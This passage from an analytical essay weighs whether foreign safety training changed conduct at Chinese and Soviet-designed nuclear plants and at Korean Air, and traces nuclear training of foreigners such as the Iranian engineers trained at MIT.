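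Yet the two companies may simply have had different procedures. EDF told Bloomberg that a leak does not necessarily require a shutdown if gas levels stay within limits. World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF* gives an industry estimate that Chinese reactors shut down to deal with fuel failures about six to eight times a year, so Chinese operators do not generally refuse to stop for this reason. CGN shut Taishan 1 down eight days after the board meeting, while maintaining that the reactor could have continued to run. World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure* reports that CGN cited "conservative decision-making" after discussions between Chinese and French engineers. EDF did not say when its French rules would have required a shutdown, so the documented difference between the companies could be as short as eight days.

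The procedural explanation fits the evidence somewhat better, mainly because Chinese operators shut down for fuel failures so often. But norms could still have played a part, because people choose the procedures. EDF had set itself a stricter rule than the law required, and the Taishan company had not adopted it, even though EDF was a shareholder. This suggests that the two organisations built different amounts of caution into their rules. It is very weak evidence of what the operators in the control room believed, since a French crew at Taishan would have had to follow the same procedures.

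EDF's motives were mixed as well. Its subsidiary Framatome had designed the reactor and supplied the fuel, and EDF was using Taishan to promote the EPR elsewhere. EDF therefore had good reason to play the problem down, which makes its statement more credible. But the statement also distanced EDF from a decision that might have gone badly.

The reactor did not return to the grid until August 2022, and its owners did not disclose the cause or extent of the damage, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage*. CRIIRAD, a French campaign group, asked in a letter whether about 70 rods had leaked. That would be 0.11% of the rods in the core, which is under the design allowance but 14 times the regulator's estimate. If the figure is right, EDF had good reason to want to stop the reactor and inspect it.

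The fault lay at least partly in what France had supplied. The French regulator, ASN, told EDF in *Réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2023) that some of the damage came from an unsuitable material in the fuel assemblies. Van Evert's *Problems for new Flamanville reactor are piling up* (2025) reports that EDF later decided to rearrange the core of its own new EPR at Flamanville because of what had happened at Taishan.

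### Training and everything else France supplied

Daya Bay received French training along with a French design, French supervision and rules that drew on French practice. Chen and Li report that its reactors were modelled on two French reactors at Gravelines and improved after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A good design can keep unplanned shutdowns low even with ordinary operators. The Chinese regulator had also sent staff to France for safety courses, according to *Guangdong nuclear power station project at Daya Bay* (1986), a document from British government files. An operator at Daya Bay might therefore have followed a rule because he believed in it, or because he expected a French-trained inspector to check.

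Daya Bay's managers also had to reassure Hong Kong, which was to buy about 70% of the electricity. After Chernobyl, more than a million people there signed a letter calling for construction to stop. The plant's co-owner was a Hong Kong company whose customers were afraid of the plant, so the managers had strong reasons to be careful regardless of who had trained their operators.

Comparing the three plants does not separate these influences. The known cover-up took place at Yangjiang, where Chinese companies had made most of the equipment and EDF was not a co-owner, so weaker French involvement could explain it. But Yangjiang was also a new plant in a fast-growing industry that was short of technicians, and inexperienced or overstretched crews may be more likely to break rules.

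Taishan had a French design, French fuel and a French co-owner, and about 100 of its operators were to train in China on a French-supplied simulator, according to World Nuclear News' *Taishan EPR simulator commissioned*. Any influence from the Daya Bay trainees would have come through CGN's management or through the people they had taught. EDF could influence the plant more directly, because its shareholding gave it access to the plant's data and allowed it to ask for a board meeting. The reactor stopped eight days after that meeting. EDF's pressure may have caused the shutdown without anyone at CGN having absorbed a French norm, but CGN may already have been planning it.

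A comparison within Daya Bay would have been more informative, because in the plant's early years engineers trained in France worked alongside colleagues trained only in China, with the same reactors, regulator and owners. An evaluator could have counted how often each group reported its own mistakes, or put both through the same simulated fault and recorded who stopped. The engineers trained in France had passed tougher selection and held more senior posts, so the evaluator would have needed to match them with colleagues of similar ability and rank.

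## Retraining the operators of Soviet-designed reactors

At Daya Bay, French training came with French reactors. After the Chernobyl accident, Western governments tried to change how crews ran Soviet-designed reactors that many Western experts wanted to close. These crews kept their reactors and employers, so a new reactor design cannot explain any improvement, but new equipment might, because donors supplied fire suits, batteries and safety displays along with the training.

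### What outside experts thought was wrong

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), followed this effort through the 1990s. GAO's *Chernobyl Accident Prompted Worldwide Actions but Further Efforts Needed* (1991) reported that experts worried most about two older designs, the RBMK, which was the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and the VVER-440 Model 230, an early pressurised-water reactor. Neither had a containment structure to hold in radioactive material after an accident, and both had poor fire protection and emergency cooling. GAO's *Concerns With the Continuing Operation of Soviet-Designed Nuclear Power Reactors* (2000) counted 25 reactors of these two types among the 59 Soviet-designed reactors still running.

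Soviet designers put production first and relied on operators to step in before a fault became an accident, whereas Western designers relied more on automatic systems. This made operators' skill especially important in Soviet-designed plants, yet many operators were poorly trained and had inadequate written procedures. In June 1991, experts from the IAEA found the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, in poor condition. The plant had so few skilled staff that the experts thought providing skilled operators would be the most valuable immediate help.

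The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reactor safety in April 1988, and two inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent July and August 1989 in the Soviet Union. In *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange With the USSR*, Callan and Brochman (1990) describe about four weeks with the seven state inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. They found that the Soviet inspectors cared more about safety than about mere compliance. These inspectors could also stop work or fine people on their own authority, which gave them much more power than their American counterparts.

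The Soviet regulator had suspected, for example, that loose insulation could clog the pumps that cool the core after a pipe breaks. It made the plant run a full-scale test, and the pumps failed within 2 to 10 hours. About 33 reactors in operation or under construction had the same potential fault. But staff at every level of the regulator were frustrated that they could not get the design agencies to correct such weaknesses.

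The regulator also punished individuals more than organisations, which gave operators who expected a fine a good reason to hide mistakes. Its investigators typically ignored bad procedures, training and management, and its regional office reviewed incident reports partly to check that blame had been assigned correctly.

The visit covered only one plant, but it suggests that some Soviet inspectors already held the norm that Western trainers hoped to teach. They lacked the other part of safety culture as the IAEA group defined it, a framework that supports people who act on the norm. So an evaluator who met safety-minded inspectors ten years later could not assume that their attitude came from Western training.

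### Visits, reviews and simulators

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 because Chernobyl had shown that they needed to cooperate. By 1991 it was exchanging staff and information among operators in 29 countries. Some Soviet-designed plants also formed partnerships with Western ones. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, an overview from the mid-1990s, credits these "twinning" programmes with helping Model 230 plants write better operating and maintenance procedures. Freyburg's Moroccan results make this kind of joint work look promising, but a count of visits measures only how much contact operators had, not whether they changed their practices.

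The IAEA had been sending review teams to plants since 1983. A team of 10 to 12 experienced people, often managers from other plants, spent about three weeks watching how staff ran and maintained the reactor, then gave the government a confidential report. By September 1991 the teams had reviewed 61 reactors. Thirteen were Soviet-designed, but none was an RBMK. The host country had to request each review and chose the reactor, so it could offer its best one. It could also ignore the recommendations, and the IAEA had made only 11 follow-up visits to check for changes.

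The largest American effort began in 1992 and came mostly from the Department of Energy. GAO's *Status of U.S. Assistance to Improve the Safety of Soviet-Designed Reactors* (1996) describes its main training projects:

- **A training centre at Balakovo, in Russia, worth $9.7 million.** Work began in April 1993. American and Russian staff wrote the courses together, and the number of Russian trainers grew from fewer than 10 to about 70. By March 1996 about 600 people had taken courses, out of roughly 5,000 who needed training for their particular jobs.
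- **A full-scope simulator for Khmelnytskyi, in Ukraine, at an estimated $12.7 million.** Twenty-two Ukrainians lived in the United States for about a year to learn how to build and maintain simulators. One left to work for an American computer company. The plant had stored its share of the parts outdoors for three years, so the switches had rusted and the Americans paid for new ones.
- **Emergency instructions, worth $13.5 million.** These told operators how to stabilise a reactor by responding to its symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause. The authors had a draft for a pilot plant in Russia in 1992, but testing, training and slow official approval meant that operators could not use even part of it until mid-1996.

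Customs officials caused further delays. In Russia, they impounded 100 American fire suits bound for the Smolensk plant and demanded duty on them. A court gave the suits to a local fire company, which could not use them and sent them to the plant about a year after the suits had reached Russia.

*Development Of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators For Soviet-Designed Nuclear Reactors*, by Kohut, Tutu and colleagues, reports nine finished simulators in Russia and Ukraine and five more under way. It lists the Khmelnytskyi simulator as complete in December 1997, a year later than first planned.

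### What the evaluators could show

GAO's *International Assistance Efforts to Make Soviet-Designed Reactors Safer* (1994) reported that donors had pledged about $785 million, but finished projects accounted for only $57 million of this. By November 1999 total contributions had reached about $1.9 billion, including $545 million from the United States.

The Department of Energy could count courses and equipment, and its performance measures mainly recorded how many plants or operators were carrying out particular tasks. Its officials told GAO that they could not clearly measure the effect of training, procedures or changes in safety culture, partly because nobody had reliable data on how safe the plants had been beforehand. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which managed much of the programme, was collecting anecdotal evidence.

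Evidence of changed conduct is scarce, and the most revealing example comes from Bulgaria. In 1991 the European Union (EU) allocated nearly $14 million to the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy for staff training, cleaning, rewiring, spare parts, tests and inspections. The IAEA found in 1992 that the reactors were safer, but one of its officials told GAO that the Bulgarians' commitment to safety had declined as Westerners left the plant, and that he did not know how to sustain the improvements.

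This looks like what Kelman calls compliance, which lasts only while somebody is watching. But the evidence is one official's impression, and the Westerners may have taken money and practical help with them when they left. Even a willing crew would do less without those.

Some people close to the programmes were more positive. Argonne National Laboratory's *International Cooperation on Safety of Nuclear Plants* reports that safety assessments improved the safety culture at plants, but the laboratory was describing its own programme. Experts from 32 countries and international organisations concluded in June 1999 that regulators and plant operations had improved. Officials in recipient countries told GAO that American aid had directly improved the safety of their reactors. These officials knew the plants well but had an interest in the aid continuing.

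Whether the aid prevented serious accidents is even harder to establish. Suppose each of the 25 worst reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of no accident at any of them over ten years would be about 78% (0.999 to the power of 250). If the aid halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 88%. A decade without an accident would therefore be likely whether or not the aid had worked.

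The president of the Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, likewise said it was impossible to judge at the end of 1997 whether safety had made any real progress. Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked* reports that less than half of the ECU 850 million (about $980 million) the EU had set aside for the safety work had been spent. The European Commission, which ran the programmes, rejected much of the criticism. CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety* reports that the Commission accepted some points but stressed the programmes' achievements in a very complex setting.

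Nearly three decades later, the European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026) examined EU projects from 2014 to 2024 in Ukraine, Armenia, Iran and Central Asia. It found that in most cases the Commission still monitored what projects delivered rather than whether nuclear safety had improved.

### Did the aid keep dangerous reactors running?

Donors wanted both to make the worst reactors safer and to close them, and these aims could conflict. In 1991 the NRC's chairman opposed any help for RBMK plants because it could look like approval for running them. By 1996 the Department of Energy planned to spend $8.5 million on maintenance methods, training and technology for those plants. GAO pointed out that better maintenance keeps parts in service longer. The department replied that its equipment did not extend the life of the reactors. GAO answered that it had claimed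 only that such help would support their continued operation.

The objection grew stronger in May 1999, when Russia's economy minister said that foreign aid was helping to modernise the country's reactors, including those the donors wanted shut.

Defenders of the aid argued that these countries would run the reactors with or without it, and that refusing to help would mean worse training and fire protection. Russian officials called closing their RBMKs "pure fantasy". Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Ukraine's electricity in 1993. A study by international lenders and energy experts put the cost of replacing the riskiest reactors in six countries at about $21 billion, more than ten times the donors' $1.9 billion.

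Both sides could be right, because aid can lower the risk each year while adding years of operation. If the yearly risk stays constant, the total risk is roughly:

total risk = risk per year × years of operation

Suppose aid cuts the yearly risk of an accident by a fifth. A reactor that would have run for eight more years can then run for ten before its total risk matches what it would have been without aid (0.8 × 10 = 8). If the aid leads the owner to run it for 15 years, people living nearby are worse off. Nobody had measured how much the aid reduced the yearly risk, so neither side could do this calculation with real figures.

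The defenders' case seems stronger where a country had no other source of power, because its reactors would have kept running largely regardless of the aid. It is weaker where aid pays for extending a reactor's life. Armenia shut both its reactors in 1989 after an earthquake and restarted one in 1995 because it lacked other energy. The European Commission concluded in 2008 that the reactor could not fully meet international standards and should close as soon as possible. Yet between 2014 and 2024 the Commission gave more than €15 million to the plant or its regulator in connection with safety upgrades and repeated extensions of the reactor's life, most recently to 2031. The European Court of Auditors judged that this contradicted the Commission's own aim, though it accepted that closure was Armenia's decision.

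### Countries that wanted to join the European Union

By 1999 the experts thought that Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had made the most progress and Russia the least. Unlike Russia, all three were seeking to join the EU. This fits the idea that outside conditions make training have a lasting effect, since a government that needs to satisfy the EU has a reason to support a strict regulator and cautious operators.

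But the countries also differed in other ways. Hungary and the Czech Republic had none of the 25 riskiest reactors, so they started from a better position. Ukraine lacked the money to meet its safety goals, and many Russian officials did not accept that their older reactors were especially dangerous.

Reactor closures show more clearly what conditions on aid can achieve. In the early 1990s, Bulgaria accepted a $28 million grant and agreed to shut its riskiest reactors by 1998 if it had enough replacement energy. Lithuania accepted $38 million and agreed to stop one of its two RBMKs by mid-1998 unless its own regulator issued a new licence. Both agreements had an obvious loophole, and all these reactors were still running in 2000.

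EU membership was worth far more than these grants, and to get it, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had to agree to close their riskiest reactors on a set timetable. All three joined between 2004 and 2007, and the last of these reactors shut at the end of 2009. Russia faced no such condition and kept running its RBMKs.

East Germany's four Model 230 reactors shut in 1990, after unification, because they could not meet West German standards. However, the unified Germany could turn to other power stations more easily than Bulgaria or Lithuania could. The prospect of EU membership was not essential to closing reactors, since Ukraine agreed with the major industrial nations in 1995 to close Chernobyl by 2000, and did so.

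These closures removed a danger without requiring operators to change their beliefs. Governments were responding to a large enough incentive, which Goodman and Jinks would call coercion rather than persuasion. To learn what such conditions add to training, an evaluator would have to compare crews who took the same courses and run similar reactors, such as the newer VVERs in Hungary and Ukraine.

### What lasted

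Change was probably most likely to last where local people had taken over the teaching. Balakovo's staff began writing courses for additional jobs themselves, and the plant paid instructors as much as operators, so good operators did not lose money by teaching. But Balakovo could not afford to spread its methods to other plants, and the Department of Energy agreed to keep helping. In Ukraine, a local company learned to make simulator control panels to American standards. Kohut and colleagues thought the future challenge would be to keep the simulators accurate and the training good.

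Low and unpaid wages were a serious obstacle. In October 1999, workers at Chernobyl and Khmelnytskyi had gone two months without pay, and Ukrainian regulators earned only $40 to $80 a month, so their organisation struggled to keep staff. NRC officials had warned in 1994 that the people they trained might not stay in their countries' regulatory bodies. If a trained inspector left for a better-paid job, she might keep the safety norms she had learned, but her old office could lose them.

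The IAEA's *A systematic approach to human performance improvement in nuclear power plants* (2001) warned managers not to assume that every human error comes from a lack of training. Even a perfect training system might not produce safe work without good supervision, sound procedures and a culture that rewards the right conduct.

It is hard to find a plant where one can see what remained after foreign support ended, because the support often continued in another form. For example, the EU lent Ukraine's nuclear operator €300 million for safety upgrades between 2017 and 2021. In 2026 the European Court of Auditors recommended that, by the end of 2028, the Commission start collecting information, with visits where necessary, on whether people use what its projects deliver after the projects finish.

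## Korean Air and the export of cockpit training

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether training has made a plant safer. Airliners crash more often, so it is easier to find out whether an airline's accident rate fell after it changed its training. Cockpit recorders also preserve what the crew said in the last minutes, which makes it easier to find out whether pilots followed a safety norm under pressure. The best-known case is Korean Air, which lost six aircraft in the ten years to 1998, hired American trainers and managers, and then had a far better safety record.

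### A first officer who does not stop the captain

One pilot flies an airliner while the other monitors, which protects passengers only if the monitoring pilot speaks up about mistakes and the other pilot listens. At Tenerife in 1977, the flight engineer of a Dutch KLM jumbo jet asked his captain whether another aircraft was still on the runway. The captain dismissed the question and continued his take-off, and 583 people died in the collision. According to Wikipedia's *Intercultural and Plane Crashes*, this accident led airlines to widely adopt crew resource management (CRM). CRM teaches crews to share information and junior members to challenge the captain.

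Junior officers often speak up too indirectly. The linguists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked captains and first officers what they would say if the other pilot were flying towards a storm. Most captains chose a command, such as "Turn thirty degrees right", while most first officers chose a hint, such as saying that the weather ahead looked mean. Malcolm Gladwell describes this experiment in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, the chapter of his book *Outliers* that made Korean Air's story famous.

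Many airlines now teach first officers a fixed sequence for challenging a captain. The first officer says that they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, then that they believe the situation is unsafe. If the captain still does not respond, the first officer takes control. This gives first officers a skill, since they no longer have to work out how blunt to be. CRM training is also meant to pass on the norm that first officers should challenge a captain who makes a mistake, and that captains should welcome the challenge.

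### Guam, August 1997

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, explains that the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain therefore had to descend in steps, checking his distance from a beacon before each one. He went below two minimum altitudes too early, and neither the first officer nor the flight engineer objected.

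The last seconds went as follows:

- **12 seconds before impact:** An automatic voice called "minimums". If the captain had begun to climb at this point, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.
- **6 seconds:** The first officer called for a missed approach, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. An aggressive climb might still have saved the aircraft.
- **4 seconds:** The captain began the missed approach, but did not pull the nose up significantly until just before impact.

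The first officer did challenge the captain clearly, but too late. The NTSB could not determine why nobody had spoken up earlier. The captain had not fully briefed his colleagues on the approach, so they may have been poorly prepared to monitor it. They may have shared his mistake about the aircraft's position, and the first officer may have been using an out-of-date chart. Or they may have noticed the errors and been unwilling to confront him. Assertiveness training would have helped only in the last case.

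The investigators also blamed the captain's fatigue and the airline's training. Korean Air's simulator sessions repeated the same few approaches and then tested pilots on them. None of those approaches involved a beacon short of the runway, like the one at Guam. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shared the blame because it had disabled a ground-based warning system that would have alerted a controller 64 seconds before impact.

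Korean Air had taught CRM since December 1986, and by 1997 it was using a four-day course adapted from United Airlines' with an outside contractor's help. The course told first officers and flight engineers to challenge the captain. The airline's training director admitted that some had been hard to teach but said this was no longer a problem. Korean Air had therefore imported American lessons on the right norm years before it had a good safety record.

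### How bad was the record?

Writers often compare Korean Air's loss rate of 4.79 aircraft per million departures with United's 0.27. Both figures come from the NTSB report and cover the ten years to the end of 1998. They include aircraft that were destroyed or not worth repairing, whether or not anyone died, but exclude losses caused by deliberate violence.

| Airline | Aircraft lost | Departures (millions) | Losses per million departures |
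|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines | 5 | 0.43 | 11.74 |
| Korean Air | 6 | 1.25 | 4.79 |
| Asiana Airlines | 1 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| Singapore Airlines | 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| US Airways | 6 | 8.99 | 0.67 |
| United Airlines | 2 | 7.27 | 0.27 |
| Japan Airlines | 0 | 1.40 | 0.00 |

The comparison is accurate but favors the American airlines. Korean Air's rate was 17 times United's, but only seven times that of US Airways. Luck also matters a good deal with only six losses, since an airline with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1.8 to 10 per million could plausibly have had that many. Even the bottom of that range is well above the American airlines' rates, so Korean Air's record was still poor.

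### The reform

Korean Air began an internal audit after the Guam crash, and a scathing report from it later leaked. Gladwell attributes the report to Delta Air Lines, which sold seats on Korean Air's flights under a code-share agreement. But according to Jeziorski and Learmount in *Flight International*, a Korean Air executive, Yi Taek Shim, said one of Korean Air's own foreign captains wrote it. Delta was carrying out a separate safety audit.

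The captain described crews who ignored checklists and skipped speed and altitude checks. He also said the airline treated former military pilots, about 60% of its crews, as an elite, which destroyed morale among the other pilots.

Most of the main changes began before the airline had an American in charge of flying:

- **Promotion:** From January 1999 Korean Air used what it called "more objective" criteria. New captains needed five years and 4,000 hours with the company, up from three years and 3,000 hours, whatever their military experience.
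- **Simulators:** In June 1999 it finalised a contract for FlightSafetyBoeing, an outside company, to take over simulator training.
- **CRM:** In May 1999 it announced that it would replace the course based on United's with one from Delta. The new course included five days on managing errors, one of them spent observing a real flight.
- **Reporting:** It planned a confidential system in which pilots could report errors without fear of punishment.

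In January 2000 David Greenberg, a former head of flight operations at Delta, took charge of Korean Air's flying and safety. He told Ionides of *Airline Business* that others had done plenty of analysis but "very little implementation" before he arrived. He appointed a Korean chief pilot for each of the nine aircraft types and a foreign deputy for each type that flew international routes. He also set up teams to check the instructors and the pilots who tested other pilots.

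The airline already had 167 foreign pilots among about 1,600 crew members in 1997, and foreigners made up 69 of the 128 captains on the older 747s, the type that crashed at Guam. In 2000 it had about 160 among 1,700. The share had not risen, so the number of foreign pilots is unlikely to explain the early improvement. But the foreign deputies had more authority than ordinary contract pilots and may have had more influence.

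Greenberg also tested the crews' English and required them to be proficient to stay at the airline. Gladwell argues that English freed pilots from the levels of deference built into Korean speech. Greenberg gave a more practical reason, that checklists and conversations with controllers abroad were in English. He accepted that two Koreans sitting side by side might not need English to talk to each other.

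The language rule also screened out some pilots. Greenberg said that "language was the filter", and that pilots who struggled could study at their own expense. If the pilots who failed to qualify were more likely to make mistakes, the accident rate could have fallen without anyone learning to challenge a captain.

Greenberg later took several of Korean Air's flight engineers to a new cargo airline, where he retrained them and put them with Western crews. He said they all began to take the initiative. This suggests that men who had been subordinate for 15 years or more could change, but Greenberg had chosen them, and their colleagues and employer had changed as well as their training.

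### The record since, and what might explain it

Two of the airline's cargo planes crashed in 1999, after it had announced many of the reforms. The crash in Shanghai killed three people on board and at least four on the ground. PlaneCrashInfo's *Airline Accident Rates* dates Korean Air's last fatal accident to 1997, but leaves out both cargo crashes. A 747 freighter had an incident while landing at Kuala Lumpur in the week of Greenberg's appointment, according to Aviation Week's *Korean Air named former Delta Air Lines Vice President for Operations*, so Gladwell was slightly too generous in 2008 when he called the record since 1999 "spotless". In 2022 an Airbus overran the runway at Cebu, in the Philippines, and was damaged beyond repair, but nobody died.

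This improvement is unlikely to be due to luck. Korean Air made about 125,000 flights a year in the 1990s. At its old loss rate and the same number of flights, it would have lost between five and six aircraft on average from 2000 to 2008. The chance of losing none would have been about 0.5%.

However, flying became safer everywhere. Boeing reports that the industry's fatal accident rate fell by 65% over two recent decades. If Korean Air's loss rate had dropped by the same 65% at the start of 2000, the chance of nine years without a loss would have been about 15%. This overstates the trend's effect, since the industry's rate took much longer to fall. The general trend probably explains part of the improvement, but not all of it.

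New equipment is another possible explanation. After Guam, Korean Air set out to install improved ground-proximity warnings on all its aircraft by the end of 2003. Simulations showed that this equipment would have warned the Guam crew about 60 seconds before impact and started telling them to pull up about 45 seconds before impact. With that much warning, the captain could have avoided the crash even if his colleagues had said nothing. ABC News' *Korean Air upgrades service, image* reports the airline's estimate that it spent $5.4 billion over ten years on safety, aircraft, technology and changing its corporate culture.

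Outside pressure grew at the same time as the training changed:

- In October 1998 the South Korean government suspended 138 of the airline's weekly domestic flights for six months. The company's president resigned the following April after government criticism.
- Delta, Air Canada and Air France suspended their code-share agreements after the Shanghai crash.
- The US Army banned its staff from flying with Korean Air, and Canada considered withdrawing its right to land or cross Canadian airspace, according to Gladwell.
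- The FAA downgraded South Korea's safety rating. This must have happened after October 1999, when the NTSB recorded that the country still had the top rating.

Shim said that an airline that failed to improve would end up "isolated in the airline industry, unable to survive". Like the countries that had to close reactors to join the European Union, Korean Air had a strong reason to change whatever its staff believed. The effects of the training and the penalties are especially hard to separate because Delta supplied the training and imposed one of the penalties.

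Before 1997, Korean Air had an American-style CRM course but faced much less outside pressure, and it kept losing aircraft. South Korea's regulator had only two operations inspectors for the airline, neither qualified on any aircraft it flew. After 1999, the airline had a new course, strong outside pressure, better supervision and stricter promotion, and the losses stopped. This rough comparison suggests that a CRM course was not enough by itself, but it does not show whether the later course was necessary, because Korean Air never tried the other reforms without it.

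Accident figures also cannot reveal whether first officers internalised the norm or challenge captains only because examiners mark them on it.

### Did Korean culture cause the crashes?

Gladwell argues that Korean Air recovered only once it acknowledged its cultural legacy. His argument uses "power distance", the psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people accept that others have authority over them. The psychologists Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt measured it among pilots from different countries. In the ranking Gladwell reproduces, South Korean pilots came second highest of 19, behind Brazilians, and Americans came 15th. He writes that this ranking closely matches the ranking of countries by plane crashes, but he gives no crash figures. Even a close match would be weak evidence for his argument, because countries also differ in wealth, terrain, airport equipment and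 regulation.

His reading of the Guam recording is also doubtful. During the descent the first officer asked, "Don't you think it rains more? In this area, here?" Gladwell treats this as a coded warning that the captain had no backup plan for landing in bad weather. But the NTSB's account of the recording gives the context:

1. Two minutes earlier, the first officer had told the captain bluntly that conditions at Guam were "no good".
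2. The captain then said that they should ask to fly around the rain.
3. The first officer asked his question about the rain.
4. The captain told him to request a diversion to the left, and the controller approved it within half a minute.

The first officer was apparently helping to plan a route around the rain, and the captain acted on what he said. Gladwell leaves out all of this except the question. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's 36 findings, none of which mentions national culture.

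Junior officers also fail to challenge captains in countries with low power distance, such as the United States. In an earlier NTSB study of accidents involving American crews from 1978 to 1990, the captain was flying in more than 80% of cases, and first officers often failed to challenge the captain's errors. Captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally, so accidents were roughly four times as likely with the captain at the controls.

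Other Asian airlines provide a further test. Wikipedia's chapter describes Japan's power distance as moderately high, but Japan's two largest airlines lost no aircraft in about 3.5 million departures. At Korean Air's rate, they would have lost about 17. Asiana, whose pilots were also mostly Korean, lost one aircraft to Korean Air's six. This comparison is much weaker, because even at Korean Air's rate Asiana would have had a 24% chance of losing no more than one.

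Deference was nonetheless a problem at Korean Air. The leaked report describes a captain who hit his first officer for a mistake, and a flight engineer who noticed something wrong and kept quiet. The airline's chairman, Cho Yang-Ho, told ABC News that a hierarchical culture had contributed to its troubles. But the report also describes flight engineers who refused to obey captains and ground staff who argued with them about fuel, which looks more like poor discipline than excessive respect. Korean Air had traditionally recruited from the military, so some of the deference may have come from the air force rather than Korean society. Culture probably made it harder for some first officers to speak up, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause of the crashes.

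The crash of a Jeju Air jet in December 2024, which killed 179 of the 181 people on board, does not yet settle anything about Korean pilots as a whole. Police have sought charges against seven transport ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). The newspaper 서울신문's *무안공항 로컬라이저 규정 위반 알고도 ‘문제없다’…국토부 공무원 7명 송치* (2026) reports that police accuse the officials of announcing that a structure holding a navigation antenna at the airport met the rules when they knew it did not. But by late August 2026 police had not referred anyone to prosecutors over the cause of the crash, according to 안's *600일 기다렸는데… 무안참사 첫 송치는 허위 보도자료 작성 국토부 공무원* (2026). The accusation, if true, is evidence about honesty at the ministry, but it does not show whether first officers challenge their captains.

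National culture may affect how an airline should teach CRM more than whether its pilots can learn it. Wikipedia's chapter reports that pilots from countries that value clear rules, including South Korea, accept standard procedures more readily than Americans do. A fixed sequence of challenges to the captain may therefore suit them, because a first officer who follows it is obeying the airline's rules rather than defying him. In Checkel's terms, the first officer would be playing a role, and the airline would need to keep assigning it to him.

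## Civil nuclear training and later weapons programmes

An engineer who learns to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel can help to make a bomb, so nuclear training carries a much greater risk of misuse than teaching pilots to challenge their captains. Since the 1950s, governments have taught nuclear engineering to foreigners, expecting them to use it peacefully. But trainees keep their skills even if their government later decides to seek weapons or is replaced in a revolution.

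### Training in exchange for restraint

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share reactors, fuel and know-how with countries that agreed to use them only for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made a similar exchange part of international law. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and in return Article IV gives them a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

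The United States applied this bargain loosely to training. GAO's *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979) explains that foreigners could study nuclear engineering there even if their country had refused to sign the treaty. American officials reasoned that trained specialists could not build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they focused on guarding those materials. The most sensitive skills are therefore enrichment, which can turn uranium into bomb material, and reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, though both also have civilian uses.

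Between 1955 and 1965, two successive schools at Argonne National Laboratory and one at Oak Ridge gave 784 places to foreigners. Japan took 121 of them, India 73, Pakistan 36 and South Africa 16. One former Argonne student later chaired Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and another headed both South Africa's Atomic Energy Board and its Uranium Enrichment Corporation. India, Pakistan and South Africa all built nuclear weapons, but Japan, which sent the most trainees, never tried to. The US government ended the courses because universities had begun to offer similar ones, not because it feared they were spreading weapons.

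University staff told GAO that foreign students also had an opportunity to "assimilate the safety and nonproliferation objectives of the United States". GAO reported this as the staff's opinion, not as a measured result. GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much the training contributed to the spread of weapons, because nobody could know the trainees' intentions or their governments' motives.

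### Iranian engineers at MIT

Iran's research reactor in Tehran sat idle for nearly a decade because the country had too few people who could run it, according to Brookings' *Sixty Years of Atoms for Peace and Iran’s Nuclear Program*. In March 1974 the Shah announced plans for more than 20 power reactors. He then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to take enough Iranians into its nuclear engineering department to nearly double the department's graduate programme.

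The Boston Globe reporter Farah Stockman later investigated what became of the Iranian students who trained at MIT, in an article that MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reprinted as *Iran’s Nuclear Vision Initially Glimpsed at Institute* (2007). Iran agreed to pay more than half a million dollars for extra professors and classroom space at MIT. An MIT professor flew to Tehran to choose students from a group that the Iranian government had selected, and the students promised to work for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization for at least two years. MIT's students voted against the plan in a referendum, and the faculty debated it at three meetings.

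The contract covered 50 students, according to GAO, and the first 25 began in September 1975. They gained practical experience on MIT's research reactor. Edward Mason, the head of the department, recalled teaching them a course on enrichment, reprocessing and fuel manufacture, as he did for students from all over the world.

The American side also had commercial motives. In 1977 the State Department asked for about $162,000 in charges for a separate course for Iranians at Oak Ridge to be waived. It hoped American companies would sell Iran six to eight reactors, and worried that pressing for the money could harm future cooperation on energy.

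The Shah fell in 1979. The Tech reports that Stockman traced 28 of the programme's 35 graduates, whose careers went in very different directions:

- **Mansour Haj Azim** stayed in Iran and became deputy director of the Atomic Energy Organization. A widely cited 1992 report named him as the supervisor of a secretive weapons-related research centre near the Caspian Sea. Iranian officials denied having any weapons ambitions.
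- **Mohammad Zaker** also stayed, and became head of a research reactor in Tehran.
- **Mohammad Moghimi** worked briefly for the organisation but returned to MIT for a doctorate. Azim visited him in Boston in 1982 and offered him a well-paid job in Iran, which he turned down.
- **Farid Bamdad** remained in the United States. The Iranian government told his brother that Bamdad must repay his tuition or serve his two years. By 2007 he was working for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in Washington.

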